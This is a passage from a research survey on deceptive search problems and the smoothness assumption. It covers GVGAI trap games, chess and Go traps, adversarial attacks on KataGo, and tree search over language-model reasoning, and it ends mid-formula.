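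The designer's choice of tree can also determine the result in advance. Nguyen and Ramanujan considered an older model in which each position has a score and every wrong move loses a fixed number of points. They proved that with two moves per position, the average result of random play after the right first move is exactly one point higher than after the wrong one, at any depth. A program that looks one move ahead and runs enough rollouts will therefore play perfectly, so they rejected the model as too easy.

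Current work still uses similar smooth trees. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) tests search methods on trees with up to 65,536 leaves, where the value of a leaf depends on the sum of random weights along its path. In the largest of these trees, leaves with the same first three moves share three of their four weights, so good leaves tend to lie near other good leaves. Such a test can show which method estimates values faster when the smoothness assumption roughly holds, but not how any of them would perform when a good leaf lies among bad ones.

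## Experiments with video games designed to deceive game-playing programs

In 2018, Anderson and colleagues tested 36 general game-playing programs, written by other people, on deceptive arcade-style video games. In DeceptiZelda, the game they built around the smoothness assumption, almost no run took the rewarding route. This doesn't establish that the smoothness assumption was the reason, because the rewarding route was also longer and the programs had other reasons to avoid it.

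### Nothing hidden, but little time

The games run in the General Video Game AI (GVGAI) framework, which hosts a contest for programs that play simple two-dimensional games the programs' developers have never seen. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest's planning track, in which a program can't read the written rules but receives the score, the position of every object, and a simulator that shows what any action would lead to. The program has one second to prepare and then 40 milliseconds per move.

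The games therefore hide no important information, so a program with unlimited time could simulate every sequence of actions and pick the best. But with six possible actions, there are 60 million sequences of 10 actions and nearly four quadrillion of 20, so the program has to choose which ones to simulate. Anderson and colleagues designed traps for three shortcuts that programs use.

A greed trap offers a small early reward that prevents the player from getting a larger one later. In DeceptiCoins, one path has a few coins close by and the other has more coins farther away, and a wall closes behind the player on either path. In SisterSaviour, the player gets 2 points for killing a hostage and 1 for rescuing one, but only a player who has rescued all three hostages can kill a scorpion worth 14 points. Greed traps deceive programs that look only a few moves ahead. A program could simulate all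 7,776 sequences of five moves and still take the nearest coins, because the larger group is ten moves away.

In a smoothness trap, the best route lies among many fatal ones. A program can miss it even if it looks far enough ahead, because it samples only a few of the possible action sequences, as UCT did in the worked example of the safe and the dangerous route. Simulating every sequence would help, but looking farther ahead doesn't.

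In a generality trap, a rule that has held so far stops holding. In WaferThinMints, the player gets a point for eating each of the first nine items, but eating the tenth is fatal. A program that checks every move in the simulator will detect this in time, but one that has learned from the first nine items that eating is good may eat the tenth.

### Two exits

The first level of DeceptiZelda has two exits. If the player goes right, they meet no enemies and find a key worth 1 point, then a closed door that gives 1 more point and wins the game, for a total of 2. If the player goes up, they enter a corridor of moving spiders, which they must dodge or kill for 2 points each. The open door beyond the spiders gives 10 points and also wins the game.

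The second level uses the same map with only one exit. The dangerous route now leads to many coins, and the player has to collect them and come all the way back to leave.

Sampling could go wrong on the first level. If we ignore the points for spiders and count a simulated game that ends in death as zero, the corridor has a better average than the near exit only when more than one in five simulations reaches the far door.

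Anderson and colleagues ran each of the 36 programs ten times on each of 11 levels. For every level they defined a "rational" result, usually a minimum score, and counted the runs that reached it.

| Level | What the best result requires | Runs out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Passing up the nearest coins | 116 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | The same, while enemies give chase | 79 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | Taking a risky path, but leaving before enemies block the exit | 138 |
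| SisterSaviour | Rescuing the hostages | 14 |
| DeceptiZelda 1 | Getting past the spiders to the far exit | 4 |
| DeceptiZelda 2 | Getting past the spiders and back | 13 |
| Butterflies | Delaying the win while more butterflies hatch | 158 |
| Flower | Letting a flower grow before picking it | 133 |
| Invest | Spending points to earn more later | 124 |
| WaferThinMints 1 | Stopping at nine | 235 |
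| WaferThinMints 2 | The same, with an exit in reach | 48 |

DeceptiZelda had the fewest successful programs, with only three ever succeeding on its first level and six on its second. But the programs did almost as badly on SisterSaviour, which is a greed trap, so a very low count isn't enough to identify the kind of trap that caused it.

Anderson and colleagues also argue that sophisticated programs are especially vulnerable because they rely on more assumptions, and they point out that the contest's usual leaders slipped in this ranking. But sophistication seems to have helped more than it hurt. Of the six leaders named in the paper, five still finished in the top nine of 36 and the other came 15th, while simple methods such as greedy search and depth-first search filled most of the bottom places.

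### Results by type of algorithm

In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues ran 25 of the programs ten more times on each level and grouped the programs by their main algorithm. Genetic algorithms in this setting usually evolve sequences of moves. The simulator scores each sequence, and the program plays the first move of the best one before planning again. Portfolio programs switch between several algorithms. The table adds up the published counts for each type.

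| Main algorithm | Programs | DeceptiZelda, both levels | SisterSaviour | DeceptiCoins 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 5 | 11 of 200 | 1 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| Portfolio | 6 | 10 of 240 | 4 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 4 | 3 of 160 | 9 of 80 | 6 of 80 |
| Other programs labelled "tree" | 3 | 0 of 120 | 12 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Hill climbing, A\*, minimax and others | 7 | 0 of 280 | 6 of 140 | 23 of 140 |

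Anderson and colleagues observe that genetic algorithms did better than most other approaches on DeceptiZelda. This fits poorly with their account of the smoothness trap, in which they name genetic algorithms as a method that assumes good solutions lie close together.

The numbers are too small to settle whether genetic algorithms succeed more often than other programs. The genetic algorithms succeeded in 5.5% of their runs, and the other 20 programs in 1.6%. If all 1,000 runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But ten runs of one program are better evidence about that program than about its type. All 11 of the genetic algorithms' successes came from two programs, MH2015 and Catlinux, and the other three genetic algorithms never succeeded in 120 runs. Of the other 20 programs, only three ever succeeded, and one of them, the portfolio program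 bladerunner, had nine of their 13 successes. If the five successful programs had been picked at random from the 25, at least two would be genetic algorithms about a quarter of the time.

The success counts also changed a lot between the two batches of runs. The second set of results seems to include the first ten runs, since on every level except Invest each program's count stayed the same or rose by at most ten. If so, these 25 programs went from one success in the first batch to nine in the second on the first DeceptiZelda level, and from 12 to two on the second level. These swings, whether caused by chance or by a change in the set-up, are as large as the difference between genetic algorithms and the rest.

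Failing all 20 runs on a level is also weak evidence that a program can't take the corridor, because a program that succeeds in one run out of ten will still fail all 20 runs 12% of the time. Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues (2025) note in *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* that many programs play differently each time and that estimating their strength often takes many trials.

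### Other reasons to take the near exit

The corridor is longer than the way to the near exit, so DeceptiZelda may be partly a greed trap. The framework's sample version of Monte Carlo tree search uses rollouts of ten moves, and OLETS, a tree search program that won the first contest, uses rollouts of five. If the far door were 30 moves away, neither program's rollouts from the start would get close to the 10 points, with or without spiders in the corridor.

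The time limit could also be responsible. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier work in which some ordinary games in the framework were still harder than others when programs had considerably more time. They didn't vary the time limit on their own levels.

A program may also take the near exit because it values a win far more than a few points. Programmers have good reason to design it that way, since the contest ranks programs by wins first and uses the score only to break ties. Suppose a program counts a win as 1,000 points and a loss as zero. The near exit is then worth 1,002 points and the far one 1,010, so the corridor is the better choice only if the chance of surviving it is above 99.2%. Even a program with perfect estimates could therefore take the near exit, and that would be the right choice under the contest's ranking.

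The number of successful runs fell from 235 in the version of WaferThinMints without an exit to 48 in the version with one. Anderson and colleagues attribute the drop to programs winning at once instead of collecting more points. They made no such comparison for DeceptiZelda.

Hybrid programs make it even harder to tell which method produced a result. The portfolio program YOLOBOT uses best-first search when a game appears deterministic and Monte Carlo tree search when it appears random. When bladerunner gets through the corridor, we don't know which of its parts was responsible. Anderson and colleagues call their own classification simple.

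One later experiment did isolate a cause, though in SisterSaviour. Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing*, combined two copies of OLETS. One copy aimed for wins and points and the other for places it had rarely visited, and the program played whichever move had the higher value. OLETS alone won 1 of 150 games, and the pair won 59. The search method and rollout length were the same, and each copy had less than half the usual time, so the change of goal must have made the difference. The idea resembles novelty search and has a similar drawback. On Plaque Attack, an ordinary game in the framework, wins fell from 96% to 30%. The 28 games in this study didn't include DeceptiZelda, so it remains open whether exploring would get a program through the corridor.

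### A control for DeceptiZelda

An experiment that separated these explanations would keep the map and change one feature at a time:

- Make the spiders harmless, with the corridor's length and rewards unchanged. If programs still leave by the near exit, the fatal routes weren't what kept them out.
- Let both exits end the game with points but without a win. If programs now choose the corridor, they had been avoiding it to secure the win.
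- Shorten the corridor, but keep the share of random move sequences that end in death the same. This tests whether the reward was simply too far away.
- Allow ten times as long per move.

Each program should use a single algorithm with a known horizon and record whether any simulation reached the far door, because a program that finds the door but still leaves by the near exit fails for a different reason than one that never finds it.

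The experiment also needs a program that draws its plans at random, with the same horizon and number of simulations. None of the 36 programs did this. If the smoothness explanation is right, the random program should find the far door more often than a genetic algorithm or UCT. If all three do equally badly, the door is merely hard to find.

This would take more than ten runs per program. Telling a success rate of 1% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence would take about 280 runs of each version, which is feasible. *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems* (Stephenson, Levine and colleagues, 2018) is based on nearly four million runs of 27 programs on 108 games, including six of the deceptive ones, or about 1,369 runs per program and game. The aim was to find the games that best tell programs apart. By score alone, Invest did this better than any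 other game, and SisterSaviour was among the ten games that were most informative together. DeceptiZelda is in none of the paper's top tens, perhaps because nearly all programs do the same thing there.

### A program that learns from the screen

Reinforcement learning works without a simulator. The program plays a game repeatedly and adjusts a neural network so that actions followed by rewards become more likely. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained A2C, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on four of the deceptive games. A2C received only the screen image, and they trained it five times on each environment, for five million frames each time. They left out DeceptiZelda, so the results concern greed and generality traps.

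The learner solved the smallest of three DeceptiCoins levels and nearly always solved the middle one. On the largest, it settled for the nearby coins. An untrained learner playing at random is likely to find the near path first, and it must then give up that path's reward to discover a better one.

In Flower, training eventually made the learner worse. At first it was clumsy, which gave the flowers time to grow more valuable. Then it found a circuit through all the flowers and completed it faster and faster, picking them while they were still worth little.

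The network's behavior in Invest gave the paper its title. The player can hand points to one of three bankers, who disappear and return later with more. Before training, the network bumped into all three by accident and did fairly well. Because every investment immediately takes away points, it first learned to avoid the bankers, and its score fell. Later it went back to the banker with the shortest delay and developed a strange routine of investing, running to a far corner, waiting there until the banker returned, and running back to invest again. The run to the corner took about as long as the banker's absence, so the reward tended to arrive when the network got there. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which were fed at fixed intervals and repeated whatever they had been doing when the food came.

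Even with the detour, the learner averaged 70 points on Invest, compared with 3.5 for the sample version of Monte Carlo tree search and 190 for the portfolio program Return42. On WaferThinMints it averaged −6.2, below all six planners in the comparison, although its training there hadn't finished. Unlike the planners, the learner can't check in the simulator whether the next bite is fatal, so it has to learn this from games in which it dies.

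### Generating deceptive levels automatically

There are few handmade levels, and a programmer can tune a game-playing program to them. In *Deceptive Level Generator*, Zafar, Mujtaba and colleagues present a program that builds all three traps into existing GVGAI games. They examined 91 games and found 31 suitable. For a smoothness trap, the generator divides the level in two. One part has the goal and some collectible items close to the player, and the other has a long path with collectible and harmful objects. A generality trap uses three levels. In the first two, the enemies stay away from the goal, so fighting them is pointless. In the third, they stand next to the goal.

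Ten programs played generated levels of five games. The best, a portfolio program called Number27, won 52% of its games, and the sample Monte Carlo tree search won 16%. Zafar and colleagues list smoothness traps as a weakness of only three programs: Number27, OLETS and a simple program that looks one move ahead, which was vulnerable to all three traps. They list greed traps as a weakness of the sample genetic algorithm and the sample Monte Carlo tree search.

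There is very little evidence for these labels. Each program played the five levels of each of the five games once, which accounts for 25 of the 250 plays, so it met only five smoothness traps. The programs also didn't play ordinary levels of the same games for comparison. The main measure was wrong for this trap because it counted a win as a success even if the goal was in the easy half and the program never tried the dangerous half.

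The generator in *Deceptive Level Generation for Angry Birds* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) has the advantage of producing a solution along with each level. In Angry Birds, the player shoots birds from a slingshot to kill pigs, and a structure may protect the pigs or collapse on them. The generator covers six kinds of deception. One resembles a greed trap, in which the level contains a large group of pigs that is easy to kill and a smaller, well-protected group. Only the first bird is the right kind to kill the protected pigs, so a program that uses it on the larger group can't finish the level.

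Each level's deceptiveness score was the share of ten standard strategies that failed on it, not including the intended solution. The average scores for the six kinds of level were between 0.89 and 0.97. But an impossible level scores 1, the maximum, and the intended solution failed on 5–19% of the levels, depending on the kind. A final check can discard those levels, but it was switched off to measure how often the generator fails. The score also can't distinguish a level that draws programs towards a wrong answer from one that is just difficult.

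### Language models on the same games

In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues had language models play GVGAI games. Unlike the planners, the models have no simulator, but they get a written description of the rules and a map made of text characters. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed, played 118 games, with two runs on each of up to five levels per game.

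It won about 10% of its games overall but every game of DeceptiZelda. Both exits of the first level count as wins, and Li and colleagues don't report which one it took, so the wins don't show that it avoided the deception. It probably took the nearer exit, because it lost every game of ordinary Zelda, where the player also has to fetch a key and avoid enemies.

In the original rules of SisterSaviour, the player can win only by killing the scorpion, which becomes vulnerable once all the hostages are rescued. GPT-4o-mini won half its games, while OLETS won 1 in 150. The model played ten games at most, so its win rate is very uncertain. A plausible reason for the difference is that a language model can be told in writing how to make the scorpion vulnerable, whereas a planner has to discover this in its simulations.

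Li and colleagues compared nine models on six games outside the deceptive set. The strongest model overall, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, won 76% of its ordinary Zelda games, the same as OLETS. A model that good might well get past the spiders, and then its choice of exit would be informative.

*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker models, small versions of the open model Qwen3, on new GVGAI mazes without enemies. Across all versions and settings, the models won about 40% of games on the easiest layouts and 12% on the hardest, and they were often wrong about their own position on the map. To test whether a game deceives such a model, an experimenter should first close the near exit. If the model can't get through the corridor even then, its use of the near exit when it is open is no evidence of a smoothness trap.

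## Tree search in working programs: chess, Go and language-model reasoning

Programs based on UCT played Go at master level on small boards by 2008, while the same method played chess badly. The first explanation was that chess is full of positions where one careless move lets the opponent force a quick win, and that sampling misses such wins. Tree search has since reached the top level in chess using neural networks, but the strongest programs still sometimes miss a winning line or misjudge a position.

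### Trap states in chess

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a level-k trap as a position in which a player has just made a bad move and the opponent can force a win within k half-moves (moves by one side). In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player replies, and the opponent wins whatever the reply was.

To see how common traps are, they stopped 200 grandmaster games at several points and searched each position exhaustively. After 47 half-moves, about 12% of the positions contained at least one move into a trap of level 5 or lower. In games where a third of the moves were random, the share was about 15%. With only 200 games, the true share for grandmaster games could easily be 8% or 17%. The 12% also includes losing moves that no grandmaster would consider, but a program without chess knowledge has to rule those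 out too.

They then ran UCT on positions with a known trap and let it examine as many positions as minimax needs to find the trap. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so the losing move should get −1. Each row below is one position.

| Trap | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | 0.020 | 0.013 | −0.012 |
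| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

UCT gave the losing move the lowest value in every row, so it would have avoided the trap in these four positions. But at levels 5 and 7 the margin was 0.01 or less, far too small to rely on.

A rough count shows why. Suppose each side always has 30 legal moves and the opponent has only one winning move at each turn. On average, one random rollout in 900 then plays out the opponent's win at level 3, one in 27,000 at level 5 and one in 810,000 at level 7. The other rollouts leave the winning line and end in nearly random results. For the opponent, the winning line is an isolated optimum, because the results of neighboring lines don't reveal it.

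More search time didn't reliably help. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT from the trap state and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax. It solved the level-3 trap quickly. At level 5, its value for the lost position stayed above −0.15. At level 7, some runs found the win after about five times minimax's effort, and others never did. UCT spent nearly 70% of its time deeper than five half-moves in the level-5 trap and nearly 95% deeper than seven in the level-7 trap, although positions beyond those depths don't affect whether the trap state is lost.

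### Soft traps and the value of a good evaluation

Most chess mistakes lose a piece or a pawn without immediately losing the game. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* therefore defines a soft trap, in which the opponent can force a large gain, as measured by some rule for scoring positions. In 50 complete grandmaster games, Ramanujan and colleagues looked for positions where minimax searches of two and eight half-moves gave sharply different values for the best move. They found at least one such position in 52% of the games. This is a share of games, so it isn't comparable with the 12% figure, which is a share of positions.

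The same paper also tested whether UCT's trouble with chess came from poor evaluations. When UCT and minimax both evaluated positions by random play, without any chess knowledge, UCT was clearly better. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 74% against minimax searching two half-moves ahead and 96% against minimax searching six, with both programs examining about the same number of positions.

Ramanujan and colleagues then replaced UCT's rollouts with GNU Chess's hand-written evaluation. With 100 simulations, the new version scored 85.5% against the rollout version with 10,000. But even with 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as a minimax search of two half-moves using the same evaluation. They concluded that the main obstacle was probably the structure of chess. This was too pessimistic, as AlphaZero later showed that a much better evaluation was enough to make tree search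 competitive.

### Why Go looked safer

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. No single event such as checkmate ends the game, so a forced win within a few half-moves is nearly impossible until the board is almost full. Random rollouts are also more informative than in chess, because an area one player dominates tends to stay with that player even under random play.

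Ramanujan and colleagues argued this from the rules without counting traps in Go, and their argument covers only traps in the strict sense. A Go player can still fall into a soft trap, where one careless move loses a group of stones worth dozens of points but the game continues. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, later turned out to have this kind of problem.

### Adding exact search to tree search

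One way to avoid traps is to stop averaging once a result is certain. MCTS-Solver, an extension of MCTS, marks a move as a proven loss if the opponent has a winning reply, however good the move's average was, and as a proven win if every reply loses. The program never samples a proven move again. This helps only after the tree has reached the end of a game, which may happen too late.

In *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, Baier and Winands added short minimax searches to look for such endings on purpose. The searches had no evaluation function, so they could recognise only wins and losses. They were tried in three places: when choosing rollout moves, when moving down the tree, and after the program had found a proven loss. Each version played 5,000 games against plain MCTS-Solver at one second per move. The table lists the games from most traps to fewest.

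| Game | Minimax in rollouts | Minimax in the tree | Minimax after a proven loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the Lion (a tiny version of shogi) | 94.8% | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| Breakthrough (a race across the board) | under 50% | 67.3% | 60.6% |
| Connect-4 | 72.1% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| Othello | 43.7% | 50.8% | 49.2% |

In the last two columns, the gains follow the number of traps exactly. This supports the trap explanation better than the chess experiments do, although it covers only four games. Othello, like Go, is decided only when the board is full, and its traps appeared only near the end of the game.

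The rollout column doesn't fit the pattern because looking ahead during rollouts slows the simulations. In Breakthrough, looking one half-move ahead in every rollout cut the number of simulations per second to about 16%. With equal numbers of simulations, that version won 67.6% of its games, and a version that looked two half-moves ahead won 83.2%.

Smarter rollouts can also be misleading. In Connect-4, looking one half-move ahead in rollouts lowered the win rate to 36.3% even with equal numbers of simulations. Baier and Winands give a possible reason. Suppose a player has four moves. One wins, and each of the others allows the opponent three replies, one that wins for the opponent and two that lose. The player can force a win, and 75% of random rollouts end in a win for the player. If the opponent takes every immediate win in the rollouts but the player's first move is still random, only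 25% do.

Later hybrids also used evaluation functions. Lanctot, Winands and colleagues (2014) stored each position's evaluation separately from its win rate, so the program could weigh the two. In *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, the best version used a short minimax search to set the starting value of each new position, and it beat plain minimax at Breakthrough. Results in other games are mixed. *Hybrid Minimax-MCTS and Difficulty Adjustment for General Game Playing* (2023) reports a hybrid that beat UCT by 55% to 40% at Reversi, which is nearly the same game as Othello. The hybrid won 30% of games at Tapatan to UCT's 50%, and none at Alquerque to UCT's 30%.

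### AlphaZero and the learned evaluation

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described AlphaZero, which kept the tree search but replaced the rollouts with a neural network. For any position, the network estimates the final result and assigns a prior probability to each move. Starting from random play, AlphaZero played 44 million chess games against itself, with 800 simulations per move. The network learned to predict the results of those games and the moves the search had visited most.

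In 100 games against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish is a traditional program that uses alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips lines which can't affect the result. The match conditions weren't ideal for Stockfish, which had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute per move. But the result still showed that Monte Carlo tree search could play chess at this level.

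Random rollouts reveal a level-5 trap only if they happen to play the opponent's winning line. A trained network may give the position a low score because the king is exposed, long before any simulation reaches checkmate. Scores then fall gradually on the way to a loss instead of dropping at the last moment, which makes the problem smoother for the search.

Averaging may also help, as it did in Painter and colleagues' Go experiments. Silver and colleagues argue that a network's large errors tend to cancel when averaged, which should hold as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

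Even with the network, the search still returns to lines that have scored well, and on the D-chain AlphaZero's selection rule has a doubly exponential lower bound unless the priors help. In one respect the rule is riskier than UCT, which tries every move at least once. AlphaZero's exploration bonus for a move is proportional to the move's prior, so the search may never try the right move if the network gives it a very low prior. With an exploration constant of 2 and a prior of 1 in 10,000, an unvisited move has a bonus of only 0.02 after 10,000 simulations and 0.2 after a million.

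### A mate that Leela missed

A program can therefore fail because the network misjudges a position that the search has reached, or because the search never reaches the position that matters. Playing the right move on the board and letting the program search again helps to tell these failures apart.

In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle. In this composed position, White can force checkmate in 15 moves, but must first give check with a knight and soon afterwards sacrifice it while already behind in material. Stockfish 14 found the mate after examining about 1.9 billion positions. Leela hadn't found it after examining 60 million, although it had used 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, based on the two programs' usual relative speeds in tournaments.

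Leela's search spent 92.5% of its positions on the wrong first move, a capture, and only 7.4% on the winning check. The network's priors were 15.8% for the capture and 7.4% for the check. When Maharaj and colleagues played the check for it, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

Leela may have been closer than this suggests. In the first test, 7.4% of the 60 million positions, or about 4.4 million, were below the check, not far short of 5.5 million. If that share had stayed the same, Leela would have reached 5.5 million after about 74 million positions in total. The network also contributed to the problem by rating the positions after the sacrifice as lost until the search had found the entire mate.

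Stockfish relies on a similar assumption about where good moves lie. It searches less deeply after moves that look unpromising, which probably made it slower to find the sacrifice. But these reductions matter less as the search gets deeper, so it eventually examined the line. One composed puzzle can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary games.

Leela's developers have described a weakness that clearly lies in the network. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), the older networks often missed ideas involving squares far apart on the board because they passed information only between neighbouring squares. The developers switched to transformers, which can relate any two squares directly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives examples where Leela's evaluations broke logical rules of chess, errors that can be detected without knowing the correct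 evaluation.

### Chess engines in 2026

Tree search remains close to the top in chess but doesn't lead. Leela won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish has won every season since, and Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 against it in the six finals from 2022 to 2025. Leela didn't reach the final in the season that ended in April 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the qualifying scores as 35 for Stockfish, 34 for the newcomer Reckless and 31 for Leela, out of 56. Chessdom reports that Stockfish then won the final 59–41.

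Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the qualifying stage. Blass (2026), in the forum discussion *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, objects that this was too few games to mean much. The earlier finals are better evidence.

This margin does not measure the difference in search alone, because Stockfish has adopted much of what made AlphaZero strong. Since 2020 it has used a small, fast neural network to evaluate positions within its alpha-beta search. For version 19, released in 2026, its developers trained this network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. The best chess program thus combines a fast, broad search with position evaluation learned from a tree search program. The two programs also run on different kinds of hardware, so no comparison between them can be entirely fair.

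### AlphaGo's fourth game

AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It lost the fourth game after Lee's 78th move, in the middle of AlphaGo's territory. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. Since AlphaGo used a prior trained on human moves to direct its search, it had probably spent almost no simulations on that move.

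But the low prior can't explain why AlphaGo misjudged the position for several moves after Lee had played the move, since the program no longer had to discover it. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, wrote that its estimated chance of winning was about 70% at that point and collapsed only around move 87. Go experts later found that Lee's move shouldn't have worked against the best reply, which AlphaGo missed.

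From a single loss, we can't fully tell the causes apart. The network may have misjudged the resulting positions, or the search may have followed the wrong replies, and a bad estimate can cause both errors.

### KataGo's blind spot

The evidence about KataGo is much stronger because researchers could repeat the failure thousands of times. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo ran at settings strong enough to beat any human, even though amateurs could beat the attacking program.

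The attack depends on Go's capture rule. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker first lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a closed ring, then gradually surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring, but its network keeps rating the position as nearly won until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

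This is mainly an error in the network's evaluation. More search helps, but slowly, because simulations that continue to the capture correct the error. The original attacker still won about 72% of games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, far more than it would in normal play. The network's estimates also guide the search, so wrongly rating stones as safe can leave few simulations for the moves that would save them.

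KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training new attackers against the improved versions. One attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. After the developer also added positions from that attacker, another won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations per move. Both attackers used rings again, but with different shapes inside them.

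The training made the attack harder, since win rates fell even as researchers looked for new versions of it, but it didn't remove the weakness. In the same paper, new attackers also beat a Go program built on a transformer, so the older architecture can't be the whole explanation. These win rates are for networks from 2023 and 2024, and KataGo has trained further since.

The smoothness assumption has partly moved into the network here. The network learns from positions in its own games and relies on similar positions having similar values. Large rings rarely occur in those games, and a position with a doomed ring looks much like one with a safe group but has a completely different value.

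### Tree search over reasoning steps

Language models produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To apply tree search, programmers treat the problem and the reasoning so far as a position and each possible next step as a move. A second model, the value model, estimates whether an unfinished solution will succeed. The simplest alternative is repeated sampling, where the model writes many complete answers independently and the program picks one by majority vote or with a checker.

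The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its reasoning model R1 and explained in January 2025 why it gave up. It had planned to follow AlphaZero by using the search to find good answers, training both the language model and the value model that judges every unfinished solution on those answers, and repeating the process. But text allows vastly more continuations than chess, so DeepSeek limited how many it explored from each point, and the search then tended to get stuck in local optima. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough for the system to keep improving.

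Limiting the number of branches can make a search miss the solution. Suppose the first step is crucial and the model proposes the right one 5% of the time. If the search keeps only four first steps, the chance that the right one is among them is 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%, and further searching cannot raise it. With 64 independent answers, the chance that at least one starts correctly is 96%.

Checking each step can also make search far more efficient than repeated sampling. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and a perfect checker recognises correct steps immediately. On average, a search that checks each step before continuing needs 20 step attempts in total, while repeated sampling gets all ten steps right in only one of 1,024 complete answers. This advantage depends entirely on whether the score of an unfinished solution predicts its final success,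 which is the smoothness assumption.

DeepSeek's report says that search can improve answers when a good value model already exists, but that the repeated cycle of search and training remains unsolved. In the same month, Microsoft researchers made such a cycle work for small models in rStar-Math. They had the model write code for each step, kept only the steps whose code ran, and rated steps by how often they led to the right final answer. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark of competition problems from 58.8% to 90%. The problems had known answers, which made the ratings far more reliable than they would be for open-ended questions.

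### Formal proofs

Formal mathematics suits tree search better because the proof checker Lean can check every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which uses a search modelled on AlphaZero's, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together earned a silver medallist's score.

The checker removes false steps but doesn't show which valid steps are useful. A proof attempt can contain hundreds of correct lines without getting any closer to the goal, and the search usually gets no reward until the proof is complete. DeepSeek's own theorem prover from 2024, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, therefore rewarded the search for reaching proof states it hadn't seen before, much as novelty search does. It proved 63.5% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of school and competition mathematics, compared with 60.2% when the model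 wrote complete proofs without tree search.

That gain is small next to what better models achieved. In April 2025 the next version, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proved 88.9% by sampling complete proofs, without tree search. Its training used proofs that another model had broken into smaller lemmas. A program can therefore succeed at formal proof without tree search. The experiment doesn't show that search is useless there, because nobody gave the stronger model a comparable tree search.

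### When search beats repeated sampling

The fairest comparison between search and repeated sampling gives both the same model and the same amount of computing. Charlie Snell and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 on the MATH problems, with a value model that scored individual steps. They mostly used beam search, a simpler relative of tree search that extends several partial solutions at once and drops those with the lowest scores. It beat repeated sampling when computing was limited, and helped most on problems of medium difficulty. With more computing the advantage disappeared, and on easy problems more search made the results worse. The search had found wrong solutions that the value model rated highly. Neither method made much progress on the hardest problems.

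This resembles KataGo's failure, except that no opponent was looking for the error. A search that optimizes an imperfect score will find places where the score is too high, and a longer search finds more of them. Repeated sampling with a value model has a milder form of the same weakness, because the model influences only the final choice, not how each solution develops.

A 2025 method from the Japanese company Sakana AI avoids DeepSeek's fixed limit on branches. At each point, it uses the scores so far to choose between generating a new answer and improving an existing one. The company tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a program can check a proposed rule against a few worked examples. With up to 250 calls to OpenAI's o4-mini model, repeated sampling found a correct solution to 23% of the puzzles, and the tree search found one for 27.5%. Adding other companies' models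 to the search raised its result to about 30%.

The test had 120 puzzles, so the difference between 23% and 27.5% is only about five puzzles. A puzzle also counted as solved if any attempt was correct, so the program would still need to choose the correct attempt.

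## Whether good solutions cluster in real problems

In most practical problems that researchers have checked, from delivery routes to proteins, good solutions lie near other good solutions, though this pattern often breaks down close to the best one. In some random problems, almost all solutions are provably isolated. Fast algorithms can still solve some of these problems by finding the rare solutions that aren't.

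### Fitness-distance correlation

The best-known measure of clustering is the fitness-distance correlation of Jones and Forrest. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the candidates' scores f and their distances d from the optimum:

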